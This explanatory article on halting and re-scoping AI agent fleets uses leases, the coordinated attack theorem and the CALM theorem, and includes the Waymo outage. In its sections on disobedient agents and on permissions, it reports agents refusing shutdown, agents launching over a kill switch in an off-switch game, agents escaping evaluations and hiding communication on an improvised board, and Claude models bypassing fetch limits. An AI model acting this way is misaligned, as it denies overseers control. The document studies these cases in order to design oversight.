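| Ten in round 1 | 9 | 2 |

Crashes shorten the wait only when the servers detect them faster than one per round. If ten servers crash in round 1, the survivors have no more crashes to allow for and need just one more round to share what they know.

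According to Moses, this led to the first protocol for simultaneous agreement that could finish before round t + 1. People had often misread the worst-case limit as a minimum for every run. Moses also disproves a conjecture that every nontrivial simultaneous task needs t + 1 rounds in the worst case. In his counterexample, called bivalent agreement, the servers always decide together after two rounds. But the task only requires each possible decision to occur in some run, so the servers may ignore unanimous inputs and, for example, decide to carry on even if they all have a request to stop.

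### The fastest protocol can be too hard to run

Moses and Tuttle generalise this work to a large class of simultaneous actions, and to machines that omit messages. One of their examples, the distributed firing squad, is close to stopping a fleet simultaneously, with "fire" meaning "halt". An outside source sends a start signal to some of the machines, perhaps at different times, and all the nonfaulty machines must then fire in the same round. In each round, every machine sends the others everything it has seen. The nonfaulty machines fire as soon as it is common knowledge among them that one of them received the signal.

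This protocol is optimal in every run, meaning that no other protocol could fire sooner with the same signals and failures. In some runs, the machines fire one round after the first signal. A machine may not know that its own connection is faulty, so Moses and Tuttle adjust the definition of E φ to require each machine to know that, if it is nonfaulty, φ is true.

The messages stay reasonably short, because a machine can send a compact diagram of which messages arrived instead of its whole history. The difficulty is calculating when the fact has become common knowledge:

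| What a faulty machine may fail to do | Testing for common knowledge |
|---|---|
| Send messages | Efficient |
| Receive messages | Trivial |
| Send or receive, if the receiver can tell which side failed | Efficient |
| Send or receive, if the receiver cannot tell | NP-hard |

NP-hard means no efficient method exists unless P = NP, which would be very surprising. Moses and Tuttle's general method needs a manageable amount of memory, but its computation time between rounds can grow exponentially. The last two rows differ only in whether a missing message identifies the faulty machine, so equipment that records which end dropped a message could make the fastest protocol practical. An operator can also accept a protocol that sometimes takes longer than necessary, since the hardness result applies only to optimal protocols.

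### Agents that reply and carry on

In all of Moses and Tuttle's models, even the faulty machines follow the protocol, and their only fault is that their messages go missing. These models don't cover an agent that replies "stopped" and carries on. Such an agent undermines the confirmed stop. If agent 613 might reply falsely, the controller doesn't know that the agent has halted, even when the reply is true. Asking again doesn't help, because the agent can repeat its answer.

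Byzantine agreement protocols let machines agree even when some of them misbehave, but they guarantee only the behavior of the nonfaulty machines. An agent that ignores a joint decision to stop counts as faulty, so the protocol can succeed while that agent keeps running.

In several experiments cited in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026), language-model agents refused to shut down so that they could complete their goals. In one, by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), agents refused even when explicitly instructed not to. An agent need not be malicious to resist, since it can achieve most goals more easily if it keeps running.

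### Agents that would each wait, but not together

Testing agents one at a time may not reveal how they behave as a group. Agrawal and colleagues show this with a version of the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. In the original game, an agent can act, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. The agent is unsure whether the action would be good or bad, while the person knows but sometimes makes mistakes. The agent is corrigible if it does at least as well by waiting as by either alternative.

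Suppose the agent's estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how erratic the person is. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the agent waits exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

An agent that is very unsure has more to gain from the person's judgement, while one that is confident, or that thinks the person is erratic, prefers to decide for itself.

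In their main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same firm, and one manager oversees both. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second gets 60%. The agents share the same actual payoff, but each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. With σ and β both equal to 1, the limit for waiting is 0.5, so each agent would wait if the other were off. The table gives the payoffs that agents 1 and 2 expect, in that order:

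| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both agents wait, agent 1 can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Agent 2 then does better by launching too. Both launching is the only equilibrium in which neither agent randomises, although it gives both a lower expected payoff than if they both waited. Each launches to avoid the risk that the manager will run only the other campaign.

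Whether an agent waits depends on how much its action adds when the other agent acts. If campaign 2 is running, launching campaign 1 moves 40% of the budget to it, which adds 0.4(u_1 − u_2), where u_1 and u_2 are the values of the campaigns. Agent 1 expects this to be 0.384, with a variance of 0.32. The limit for waiting is now 0.32/2 = 0.16, which is below 0.384, so agent 1 no longer waits.

If the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, agents that are each corrigible are also corrigible as a group, however many there are. But this depends on exact additivity. If μ is 0.4 and the two actions together are worth 0.15 more than the sum of their separate values, the relevant mean rises to 0.55, above the limit of 0.5.

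Agrawal and colleagues report that they found the same failure with many other ways of combining the payoffs, which suggests that the advertising example is not contrived, even though its agents are already close to that limit on their own. But their model assumes that agents choose at the same moment, cannot communicate and have fixed beliefs, and their analysis of non-additive payoffs covers only two agents. Communication might help agents coordinate on waiting, but it would also let them mislead each other. Real language-model agents may not calculate expected payoffs at all.

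An earlier version by Agrawal and colleagues has an example with two nations' cyber-defence systems. Each system gets 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act. Both outcomes are equilibria. A system that waits while the other acts gets only 2, so if each expects the other to act, they may fail to wait even when waiting together is best for everyone.

In the advertising game, launching a campaign means overriding the manager's kill switch. If the agents could not override it, the table would lose its first row and first column, and each agent would do better by waiting, whether the other waited or switched off. The operator would not have to change what the agents want or believe about each other.

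### Stopping agents from outside

The theorems about knowledge assume that agents follow the protocol, so a stop that has to work on disobedient agents should not depend on their consent. It should cut off something they need:

| What the operator cuts off | What carries out the stop | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | The host that runs the agent's virtual machine | Jobs the agent started elsewhere |
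| Credentials | The services that check them | Requests already accepted, and work on the agent's own machine |
| Network access | Equipment outside the agent's machine | Work on that machine, and jobs already sent out |
| Model access | A gateway between the agent and its model | Actions already under way |

An operator can combine these methods. For example, a bank can reject an agent's credentials immediately, and the host can shut down the agent's virtual machine a few seconds later.

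Outside enforcement also makes confirmation more reliable, because the host replies instead of the agent. Suppose the fleet's 1,000 virtual machines run on 50 hosts, 20 to a host. Each host shuts down its machines and sends one report, so the controller needs 50 reports instead of 1,000 replies. A chain of messages must still follow every halt, but the halts now happen at the hosts. This works only if the hosts' software is trustworthy and the agents don't have permission to change it.

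The gateway that enforces a stop can crash as well, and the operator has to choose whether agents then lose access or keep it. Cutting off access is safer when agents may be dangerous, but one crash can then halt work across the fleet. Copies of the gateway reduce this risk, but every copy has to receive the stop order.

Security companies have begun to sell controls of this kind. CrowdStrike (2026) advertises an AI Kill Switch that uses the company's software on each machine to terminate malicious agents "in real time" and stop them from running again anywhere in the organisation. But EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reported on 3 November that the version on sale blocks an agent's access to its models through a connected gateway. CrowdStrike planned to add termination on the machines soon, but had given no date. The company's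 own summary of the launch likewise describes control over model access and a foundation for containing agents later.

An agent that loses access to its model cannot choose new actions, but actions it has already started can still finish. The gateway has no effect on model calls that bypass it.

CrowdStrike also advertises an identity service for agents. The company says the service can adjust agents' access as the risk changes, give them short-lived credentials with narrow permissions, and record which agent took each action. If it works as described, and company systems check the credentials each time an agent acts, an operator could cut an agent off from those systems without its cooperation.

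## Permissions that expire unless renewed

Nearly every stop described so far needs a message to get through, even when a bank or a host enforces it instead of the agent. An operator can remove that need by giving each agent a lease, a permission that ends at a stated time unless the controller renews it. To stop an agent, the controller stops renewing its lease. No message has to arrive, so the permission expires even if a cable is cut or the network is flooded.

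*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced the idea for file servers. A workstation keeps its own copy of a file so that it does not have to fetch the file every time. The server grants a lease with the copy, for, say, ten seconds, during which nobody may change the file without the workstation's approval. If someone wants to change the file and the workstation has crashed, the server waits until the lease runs out and then allows the change, without having to find out what happened to the workstation.

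Leases also let a controller know that an agent's permission has ended without hearing from the agent, even on a network that can lose any message. The controller knows this after a certain time because the permission has ended in every possible run that fits the controller's history. Without leases, a controller that hears nothing from an agent can never tell whether the agent is still running.

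### When the last effect ends

Suppose the controller sends an agent in the example fleet its last renewal when the controller's clock reads 12:00:00, and the renewal expires at 12:01:00.

1. The agent's clock may be 20 milliseconds behind the controller's. It reads 12:01:00 no later than 12:01:00.02 on the controller's clock.
2. An action that the agent began just before then can last another 60 seconds.
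3. The last effect therefore ends by 12:02:00.02 on the controller's clock, about 120 seconds after the last renewal.

In general,

last effect ≤ expiry time + clock error + longest action in flight

The bound does not include the message delay, because each renewal has an absolute expiry time. If the network delays a renewal by an hour, the renewal has already expired when it arrives. A renewal valid for 60 seconds from receipt would let the agent run for another minute.

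Delay shortens the time an agent can use a lease, as Gray and Cheriton's formula for the effective term shows. If a 60-second lease takes 500 milliseconds to arrive and the agent's clock is 20 milliseconds fast, the agent can use the lease for only 59.48 seconds. With the same delay and clock error, a lease of less than 520 milliseconds could expire before it arrived.

As with a scheduled stop, an agent with a slow clock runs too long. A fast clock at the controller is also dangerous, because the controller may give the agent's work to a replacement too early. The opposite errors only end permissions early or delay the replacement. Gray and Cheriton add that clocks need not agree if their drift has a known limit, because a lease can state a duration instead of an expiry time. To keep this safe when messages are slow, the agent should request each renewal and count the 60 seconds from when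 it sent the request. The controller grants the lease after that, so the agent's count runs out first, apart from drift.

### Who has to check the expiry time

The bound holds only if something reliable prevents actions from starting without a valid lease. Like any stop that has to work on disobedient agents, this check belongs outside the agent, in the bank that receives the payment, the host that runs the virtual machine, or a gate like Khan's.

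The bound also depends on when the gate checks the lease. If it checks when an action starts, the bound still includes the 60 seconds of unfinished work. Khan's gate checks just before each effect, so it approves the last effect about 60 seconds after the last renewal.

Only the controller should be able to renew leases. If agents could renew them for each other, two agents could keep each other running forever. An agent that starts another could pass on part of its own lease, provided the child's lease expires no later than the parent's. An unregistered agent gets no lease, so it can't do anything that requires one. This is a large advantage over a confirmed stop based on replies, which can look complete while an unregistered agent is still running. Leases don't prevent actions that don't require one, such as attacking an outside computer over an open internet connection.

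Gray and Cheriton describe two ways to reduce the overhead of leases that would also help a fleet. For files that many machines read, the server can broadcast one renewal to everyone at regular intervals, leaving out any file that needs to change. A controller could likewise broadcast a signed list of the agents that may continue, and stop an agent by leaving it off the list. The second method lets a server recover from a crash that erased its other records, as long as it has stored the length of the longest lease it ever granted and waits that long after restarting. If a restarted controller does the same, and also waits for actions in flight to finish, no old permission will still be having effects, even if the controller has lost its record of which agents it had.

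### The theorem still applies

The coordinated attack theorem still applies when permissions are leases. For example, two agents might hold leases that end at noon, with continuing past noon corresponding to the generals' attack. The network may lose any renewal, each agent acts on its local history, and neither continues if no renewal arrives. If the operator also requires that neither agent continue past noon unless the other does, the premises of the result that Halpern and Moses proved for the generals are met, so neither agent ever continues past noon, even if every renewal arrives.

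Any renewable lease can therefore let one agent continue while the other halts. If a renewal reaches the debit agent but not the credit agent, the debit agent can still withdraw $10,000 from one account after the credit agent has halted without depositing it in another.

Leases change which error occurs when the network loses messages. A lost stop order leaves an agent running when it should have halted, whereas lost renewals halt an agent that should have kept running. Leases therefore suit an operator who fears a failure to stop more than an unnecessary halt.

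### The cost in false stops

Suppose the controller renews each 60-second lease every 15 seconds. A renewal sent at noon extends the lease to 12:01:00. The controller sends the next three renewals 15, 30 and 45 seconds after noon. If the network loses all three, the lease lapses, because the controller sends the fourth at 12:01:00, too late to prevent a gap.

With 1% independent loss, the chance of losing any three given renewals is one in a million. The fleet is due 5.76 million renewals a day (5,760 per agent), so about six times a day an agent halts when nobody wanted it to. In 99% of these cases, the next renewal arrives about half a second after the lease lapses, and the agent could resume. But it should do so only if the controller has not already given its work to another agent.

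A longer lease makes false stops rarer but lets agents run longer after the controller cuts them off:

| Lease, renewed every 15 seconds | Losses in a row that end it | False stops in the fleet | Last effect after the last renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 1 | About 57,000 a day | 90 seconds |
| 45 seconds | 2 | About 570 a day | 105 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 3 | About 6 a day | 120 seconds |
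| 75 seconds | 4 | One in two and a half weeks | 135 seconds |
| 90 seconds | 5 | One in about five years | 150 seconds |

Each extra 15 seconds divides the number of false stops by 100. But if the agents are attacking outside computers at ten requests a second each, 1,000 of them can send 150,000 more requests in that time.

Keeping the lease short and renewing it more frequently is often better. With a renewal every ten seconds, a 60-second lease lapses only if five renewals in a row are lost, and the fleet has one false stop about every three years. The bound stays at 120 seconds, but the controller sends 100 messages a second instead of 67.

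None of this arithmetic holds when an outage cuts the controller off from the whole fleet. With renewals every 15 seconds, a 60-second lease always outlasts an outage of less than 30 seconds and never outlasts one of more than 45. More frequent renewals hardly help, just as sending extra copies of an order didn't. To always outlast a five-minute outage, the lease would have to be longer than five and a half minutes, and the final effect could then come six and a half minutes after the last renewal.

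Operators can reduce the trade-off by using stop orders and leases together. A single stop order halts most agents within half a second. Leases can then be somewhat longer, because they only have to stop the few agents that miss the order.

Leases even make an all-or-none stop possible, if the operator accepts accidental stops. Suppose every agent replies to each renewal, and the controller permanently stops renewing all leases once any agent has left three renewals in a row unanswered. If one agent halts and stays halted, it stops replying, and all the others halt within two minutes. The theorem allows this because silence makes every agent halt under this rule. But both renewals and replies can get lost. At 1% loss in each direction, lost messages would trigger the rule about 45 times a day if the operator restarted the fleet each time. The rule would not prevent split payments either,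 since some agents keep running for up to two minutes after the first has halted.

### When halting is the danger

An agent that processes invoices can halt six times a day without much harm, but a car that halts in the middle of a junction may do a lot of harm.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's robotaxis treat dark signals as four-way stops, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in requests for confirmation. The spike delayed answers, and waiting cars added to the congestion.

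In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo counted 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area. The cars drove on after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve them after the rest. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports that stalled Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the outage. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a public hearing in March 2026 that city staff called Waymo's emergency-services hotline 31 times on the evening of the outage, and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold.

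These cars had no leases in the strict sense, but they followed a similar rule. A car that had asked for confirmation stayed where it was until an answer came. Waymo says the answers were late because requests had queued, not because the network lost the answers. The company has about 70 remote assistants, and just over 800 of its cars entered the affected area. If all 800 had asked at once and each answer took 30 seconds, the last car would have waited six minutes, even with every assistant working on San Francisco. A staff large enough to handle independent requests can be far too small when one event makes all the cars ask at once.

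Several outside experts had suspected another cause. They said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that the blackout had probably interrupted cellular service between the cars and the remote staff. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, considered that possibility and also poor handling of the queue, and noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, an operator may have to release the cars in a particular order, which is hard if its software treats each car separately.

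More than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis similarly froze at the same time in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Some stopped on elevated roads, and passengers were trapped for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). Reuters (2026) reported the next day that police blamed a "system failure" and that the cause was still under investigation. Analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggested that trouble with cloud communication or the cars' software had triggered a "safe stop", and that its designers may not have allowed for a failure on this scale.

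### What a safe default requires

A self-driving car's fallback state is called a minimal risk condition. According to Stanford CIS, the standard example has always been a stop on the shoulder or elsewhere out of traffic. Simply braking in an active traffic lane is easier to program but does not count as one.

An agent must be able to reach its safe state without help, since it may have lost contact with everyone. When a car's lease expires, the car should lose the right to take new passengers but keep the right to drive to the kerb. If finding a place to stop takes up to three minutes, that time replaces the longest action in the bound. A 60-second lease then guarantees that the car is parked within about four minutes of the last renewal. The operator has to be able to show that the three-minute limit holds in heavy traffic, when many other cars are also looking for a place to stop.

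The state must also be safe if the whole fleet enters it at once. One parked robotaxi is harmless, but 800 could fill a district's kerbs and block the fire hydrants, a problem that testing cars one at a time would not reveal.

After the San Francisco outage, Waymo changed how its cars handle dark traffic signals. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, explained that the company can now tell the fleet about a regional outage, so cars can proceed without asking remote staff for confirmation. This reduces the staff's workload, but a car that had already lost its connection would not receive the notice.

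Some software agents are dangerous to halt for a different reason. Agent W, which monitors the dangerous agent X, must not halt while X is still acting. If the controller renewed their leases separately, the network could lose W's renewals but deliver X's. Instead, the controller can renew only W's lease, and W can grant X a lease that always ends 61 seconds before W's. If W's renewals stop, X's lease ends first, and X's last action finishes before W halts, with no acknowledgement needed. If W crashed, X would still run unwatched until its lease ended.

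### People who must stop an activity if in doubt

The same reversal of the default works for people. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced such a rule for the researchers and security engineers who respond to alerts from its monitoring systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), anyone responding to one of the most severe alerts is expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

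Under the new rule, uncertainty counts in favour of a pause. The opposite rule would require responders to prove that something was wrong before interrupting an expensive training run, and that can take a long time. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or realise how much the agents' communication mattered.

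The 30 minutes are only part of the delay. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the monitoring tools are designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, so an hour can pass between detection and the pause. In that hour, an agent sending ten requests a second would send 36,000. A pause within an hour might still have been fast enough in July, because OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

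This rule is weaker than a lease because a person has to carry out the pause. If the responders miss the alert, the activity continues. A lease would pause the activity automatically after 30 minutes unless a responder intervened, which is closer to OpenAI's stated goal of autonomous shutdown.

The rule also starts only when there is an alert. If a monitor crashes, misses something or was never switched on, the activity continues. In July, for example, OpenAI's monitors of its models' written reasoning were not running on the evaluations in which the agents escaped. Fortune also notes research showing that such reasoning does not always reflect a model's real goals, so even a working monitor can miss a problem. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. It could enforce that requirement with a lease that only a working monitor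 can renew, so that no evaluation could run unmonitored for longer than the lease. A working monitor that missed a problem would still renew the lease.

### Chips that need a renewed licence

Governments might want to stop AI systems whose operators do not cooperate. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes that data-centre AI chips should work only with an up-to-date operating licence. A security module on each chip would stop it from working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed the licence key. Either could refuse if, for example, the owner had obtained the chip in breach of export controls.

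Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, explains why such a switch has to work by expiry. There is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, physically shielded and not connected to the internet. Petrie's design puts thousands of small security blocks on each chip, every one of which controls some essential operation:

1. The block generates a random number and sends it out.
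2. The authoriser signs a licence for that number. An old licence does not fit a new number, so the owner cannot use it twice.
3. The block checks the signature and adds to its usage allowance.
4. Every operation subtracts one from the allowance. At zero, the block stops working.

To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about half a percent of the area of a current AI chip.

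Because the blocks count operations, they need no clock that an owner could set back. But the licence then limits the amount of computation rather than how long the chip can run. If a licence covers one day at full speed, the owner can run the chip at a tenth of that speed for ten days. The allowance returns to zero when the chip loses power, so the owner cannot save it for later by switching the chip off.

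Expiring licences involve the same trade-off between false stops and late ones, but over longer periods. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that owners have time to restore a broken connection or carry the licences to the chips on a storage device. But a stolen chip could also keep running for days. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing keys, all the chips would stop permanently, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places.

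Both proposals depend on hardware that can resist tampering by its owner. CNAS says leading chips already have many of the necessary features, but commercial versions are not usually designed to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access. It estimated in 2024 that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop adequate protection. Replacing the chips already in use would take longer, and until then an AI system could avoid the licences by running on older chips.

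## Changing what agents may do while they run

A controller may want to change what its agents are allowed to do, which is called re-scoping, instead of halting them. Re-scoping can be harder than stopping because, while the new rules spread, some parts of the system follow them and others still follow the old ones, and this mixture can allow something that neither set of rules allows. A stop order does not mix rules in this way, since agents that have not yet halted keep the permissions they already had.

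Suppose agent A writes code and agent B reviews and releases it. The operator separates the two jobs so that no agent can put its own code into use. A code repository checks who may write, and a release service checks who may release. The controller now wants A and B to swap roles, so it sends the new rules to both services. In the example fleet, one service may receive them up to 480 milliseconds before the other:

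| Repository's rules | Release service's rules | Who can write | Who can release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | A | B |
| Old | New | A | A |
| New | Old | B | B |
| New | New | B | A |

Whichever service switches first, one agent holds both permissions until the other service switches. If the network loses one of the two messages, the agent may keep both permissions until the controller resends it. A single service that checked both permissions could avoid this by switching them in one step.

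### Withdrawals and grants

The swap consists of two withdrawals (A loses the right to write, B loses the right to release) and two grants. Withdrawals alone cannot give an agent a forbidden combination of permissions, because they never add permissions. Services can also apply them in any order with the same result. If one notice withdraws A's right to write and another withdraws its access to customer data, a service that has received both refuses both kinds of request, whichever notice came first. A withdrawal can still do harm, for example if a monitoring agent loses its access before the agent it monitors does.

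Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations in October 2026, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or used link shorteners to get around limits in their fetch tool. According to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026), the restriction covers all internal evaluations and lasts until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents.

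A restriction like this can reach evaluations in any order, because an evaluation it has not reached yet can do only what it could do before. Restoring access is different because it is a conditional grant.

Some grants are as easy to make as withdrawals. For example, the controller can give agents permission to read a new manual at any time. But it can safely give A permission to release code only once A can no longer write code anywhere. If the repository runs on three servers, the controller must wait until it knows that all three have applied the withdrawal of A's write permission.

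### Which changes need coordination

The CALM theorem draws this line for distributed programs in general. CALM stands for "consistency as logical monotonicity". As Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019) explain in *Keeping CALM*, machines can carry out a task consistently without coordination exactly when the task is monotonic, meaning that new information never forces them to take back an answer. If P(S) is the set of answers that a program P gives for the information S, then P is monotonic if

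S ⊆ T implies P(S) ⊆ P(T)

A program is consistent here if it reaches the same answers whatever order its messages arrive in. Coordination is harder to define, because machines also exchange messages just to share data. In the proof by Ameloot and colleagues, a message counts as coordination if the program needs it no matter how the data is spread out, even when one machine already has all of it.

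Hellerstein and Alvaro illustrate the theorem with two tasks that look alike. In the first, machines look for deadlocks, which are circles of transactions that each wait for the next. A machine that finds such a circle can report it at once, because no information it receives later will make the circle disappear. In the second, machines look for stored objects to delete because nothing refers to them any more. A machine that has found no reference to an object must check with all the other machines before it can safely delete the object, because any of them may hold a reference.

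A single notice is enough to show that the controller has withdrawn A's right to write, which makes the withdrawal similar to a deadlock. Showing that no service still accepts A's code requires an answer from every service, because any service that has not answered may still accept it. The same difficulty arises in showing that an object has no references. The withdrawal therefore needs no coordination, but a grant that depends on it does.

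Ameloot and colleagues also show that monotonic programs are exactly the programs that don't need a list of the machines on the network. A withdrawal can therefore spread from service to service without such a list. The grant, however, requires a complete list of the services that accept A's code. If an old copy of the repository is missing from the list, the controller can collect every confirmation it expects and still grant too early, much as it can report a complete stop while an unregistered agent is running.

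The theorem also applies to network failures. If the network splits in two, each half can keep applying the withdrawals that reach it, but a grant that needs confirmation from the other half must wait.

But consistency in this sense does not guarantee that withdrawals take effect quickly. Although all the services end up with the same set of withdrawals, each keeps accepting A's code until a notice arrives, because the decision to accept a request is not monotonic. It depends on somebody having granted the permission and nobody having withdrawn it, and the next message may be a withdrawal.

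Hellerstein and Alvaro describe the same difficulty in Amazon's shopping cart. The servers keep one growing set of items the customer has added and another of items deleted, so these updates can arrive in any order. Checkout must come last, because a server that processes it too early misses updates still on their way. To prevent this, the checkout message can list every update that came before it, so that a server can wait until it has them all. A request from an agent could likewise list the rule changes that came before it, or carry a version number that stands for the list.

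If the services keep every withdrawal forever, the controller must use a new name, such as "write permission 2", to give A its permission back. A late copy of the notice that withdrew "write permission 1" then doesn't affect the new grant. Databases keep similar marks, called tombstones, for deleted items. The machines must coordinate before discarding old tombstones, but they can do so in the background.

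*Complete CALM* (2026) points out that, for non-monotonic tasks, earlier versions of the theorem show only that coordination is needed, not where. In the swap, coordination belongs between the withdrawals and the grants.

### Withdraw, confirm, then grant

The most direct remedy puts a wait there:

1. The controller tells the repository to withdraw A's right to write, and the release service to withdraw B's right to release.
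2. Each service applies its withdrawal, finishes or cancels any request it has already accepted from that agent, and then confirms.
3. Once the repository has confirmed, the controller tells the release service to let A release. Once the release service has confirmed, the controller tells the repository to let B write.

Neither agent ever holds both permissions, but there is a gap in which nobody can write, or nobody can release. Suppose the release service applies its withdrawal after 20 milliseconds, and the repository applies its own after 500. The repository's confirmation and the grant to A then take another 500 milliseconds each. Nobody can release code for 1.48 seconds, or for 61.48 seconds if the repository first has to finish a 60-second request. A lost message makes the gap longer but cannot produce a forbidden combination of permissions.

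An operator might wait for a fixed time instead of collecting confirmations, but this wait is safe only if network delay has a firm upper limit. Mizrahi, Saat and Moses (2015), in *Timed Consistent Network Updates*, study the same problem in networks where a central controller configures the switches. They examined 20 sets of delay measurements from working networks. The delay that only one round trip in 100,000 exceeded was on average 19 times the mean delay, and in some networks it was almost 100 times the mean. A wait based on typical delays will therefore sometimes be too short.

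### Acting in a set order

Withdrawing one right before granting the other is an example of what Ben-Zvi and Moses call Ordered Response in *Agent-time Epistemics and Coordination* (2012). A trigger sets off a series of actions by different agents, and each action may happen only after the one before it. Here the trigger ψ is the fact that the controller has ordered the swap. The repository withdraws A's right to write, and then the release service grants A the right to release.

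The release service must know that the repository has acted, and the repository acts only if it knows ψ, so the release service must know that the repository knows ψ. Moses proves the general rule that when agents 1, 2, 3 and so on have to act in that order, agent j can act only if

K_j K_(j−1) … K_1 ψ

The theorem assumes that ψ stays true once it becomes true, that each agent's actions depend only on its local state, and that each agent remembers having acted. Each further action requires one more level of knowledge, so ten actions in sequence need ten levels. A simultaneous switch would need common knowledge of ψ, which has infinitely many levels. An ordered change is therefore possible on networks where a simultaneous one is not.

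The right level of knowledge may not be enough, because an agent can know ψ for some time before it acts on it. The repository should therefore confirm a withdrawal only after applying it, as with a confirmed stop.

Without clocks or limits on message delay, this knowledge also requires a chain of messages that passes through the agents in the order they act. Clocks and limits on delay relax this requirement. *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* (2011) proves that, with them, ordering a series of actions requires a structure called a centipede, which combines message chains with guarantees about time.

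A small centipede would work for the swap. At noon, the controller sends the withdrawal to the repository and tells the release service that it has done so. The withdrawal is guaranteed to arrive within 500 milliseconds, so when the release service's clock reads 520 milliseconds past noon, the release service knows that the repository has the withdrawal, although the repository has sent nothing. If the repository applies withdrawals on receipt, the release service can then let A release. The message to the release service is the body of the centipede, and the delivery guarantee is a leg.

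### Version numbers

Even a perfectly ordered swap leaves a loophole. A may have written code before the swap that nobody has released yet, and once A gets permission to release, it can release that code itself. The operator wanted to prevent A from releasing its own code, but A can do so without ever holding both permissions at once.

Version numbers close the loophole. Call the old rules version 7 and the new ones version 8. The repository marks each piece of code with the version under which it accepted the code, and the release service applies the rules of that version:

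| Mark on the code | Who wrote it | Who may release it |
|---|---|---|
| Version 7 | A | B |
| Version 8 | B | A |

The mark has to stay with the code. If only the requests carried version numbers, A could write code under version 7 and then request its release under version 8. The repository also has to attach the mark, since an agent that chose its own marks could choose whichever rules suited it.

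Network engineers use the same method for packets of data, as Mizrahi and colleagues describe. The controller first installs the new configuration alongside the old one on the switches in the middle of the network. It then has the switches at the edge mark incoming packets for the new configuration. Each packet therefore crosses the network entirely under one configuration. Once the last packets using the old configuration have left the network, the switches delete it.

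The release service first installs version 8 and confirms that it has done so. The repository switches to version 8 only after that confirmation, so the release service never receives code whose rules it does not have. B can then write new code while it is still releasing A's old code. It holds both permissions, but never for the same code, and work continues without a gap. When B has dealt with the last of the version 7 code, the controller tells the release service to delete version 7.

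This is too slow if the old rules are dangerous. In that case, both services should refuse everything marked version 7 as soon as they have version 8. Code that A has already written stays unreleased until another agent reviews it and submits it again. If requests also carry version numbers, an agent that missed the change will have its requests refused until it fetches the new rules.

A service that missed the change is more of a problem, because it keeps accepting requests marked version 7. It can catch up when it receives its first version 8 request, provided it fetches the new rules before answering anything else. But if it receives only version 7 requests, it can't tell that its rules are out of date. The controller can deal with this by giving each version of the rules an expiry time, as with a lease.

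### A scheduled switch

The operator can also have both services switch at a set time. If they switch at noon, each by its own clock, the mixture lasts at most 20 milliseconds instead of 480. That is still long enough for an automated request, and Mizrahi and colleagues note that some changes, such as those to security policies, must be made without any inconsistency.

Their solution is to schedule the phases of a change at different times. In the swap, both withdrawals could take effect at noon and both grants 20 milliseconds later. Since the clocks differ by at most 20 milliseconds, neither service reaches the time of the grants before the other has reached noon. There is therefore no mixture, and the gap at each service lasts 20 milliseconds if no request is still in progress.

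But if the repository never receives its withdrawal and the release service does receive its grant, A holds both permissions from just after noon. To prevent this, the controller can send the scheduled withdrawals, wait until both services confirm that they have stored them, and then send the scheduled grants. A and B keep working while these messages travel. The controller can send the grants before the withdrawals happen, because it knows that the withdrawals will happen before the grants take effect. If the network loses a grant, the only result is that an agent waits longer for its new permission.

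Mizrahi and colleagues tested scheduled changes on 50 machines, using a three-phase update that ended with deleting the old configuration. From the delays they measured, they calculated the longest that an update of 48 switches could take from the first change to the last. This worst case is about 670 milliseconds if the controller starts each phase itself, and about 4 milliseconds if it schedules all three in advance. Most of the difference comes from their controller software, which took up to 5 milliseconds between messages. If it could have sent all the messages of a phase at once, the 670 milliseconds would have fallen to about 15.

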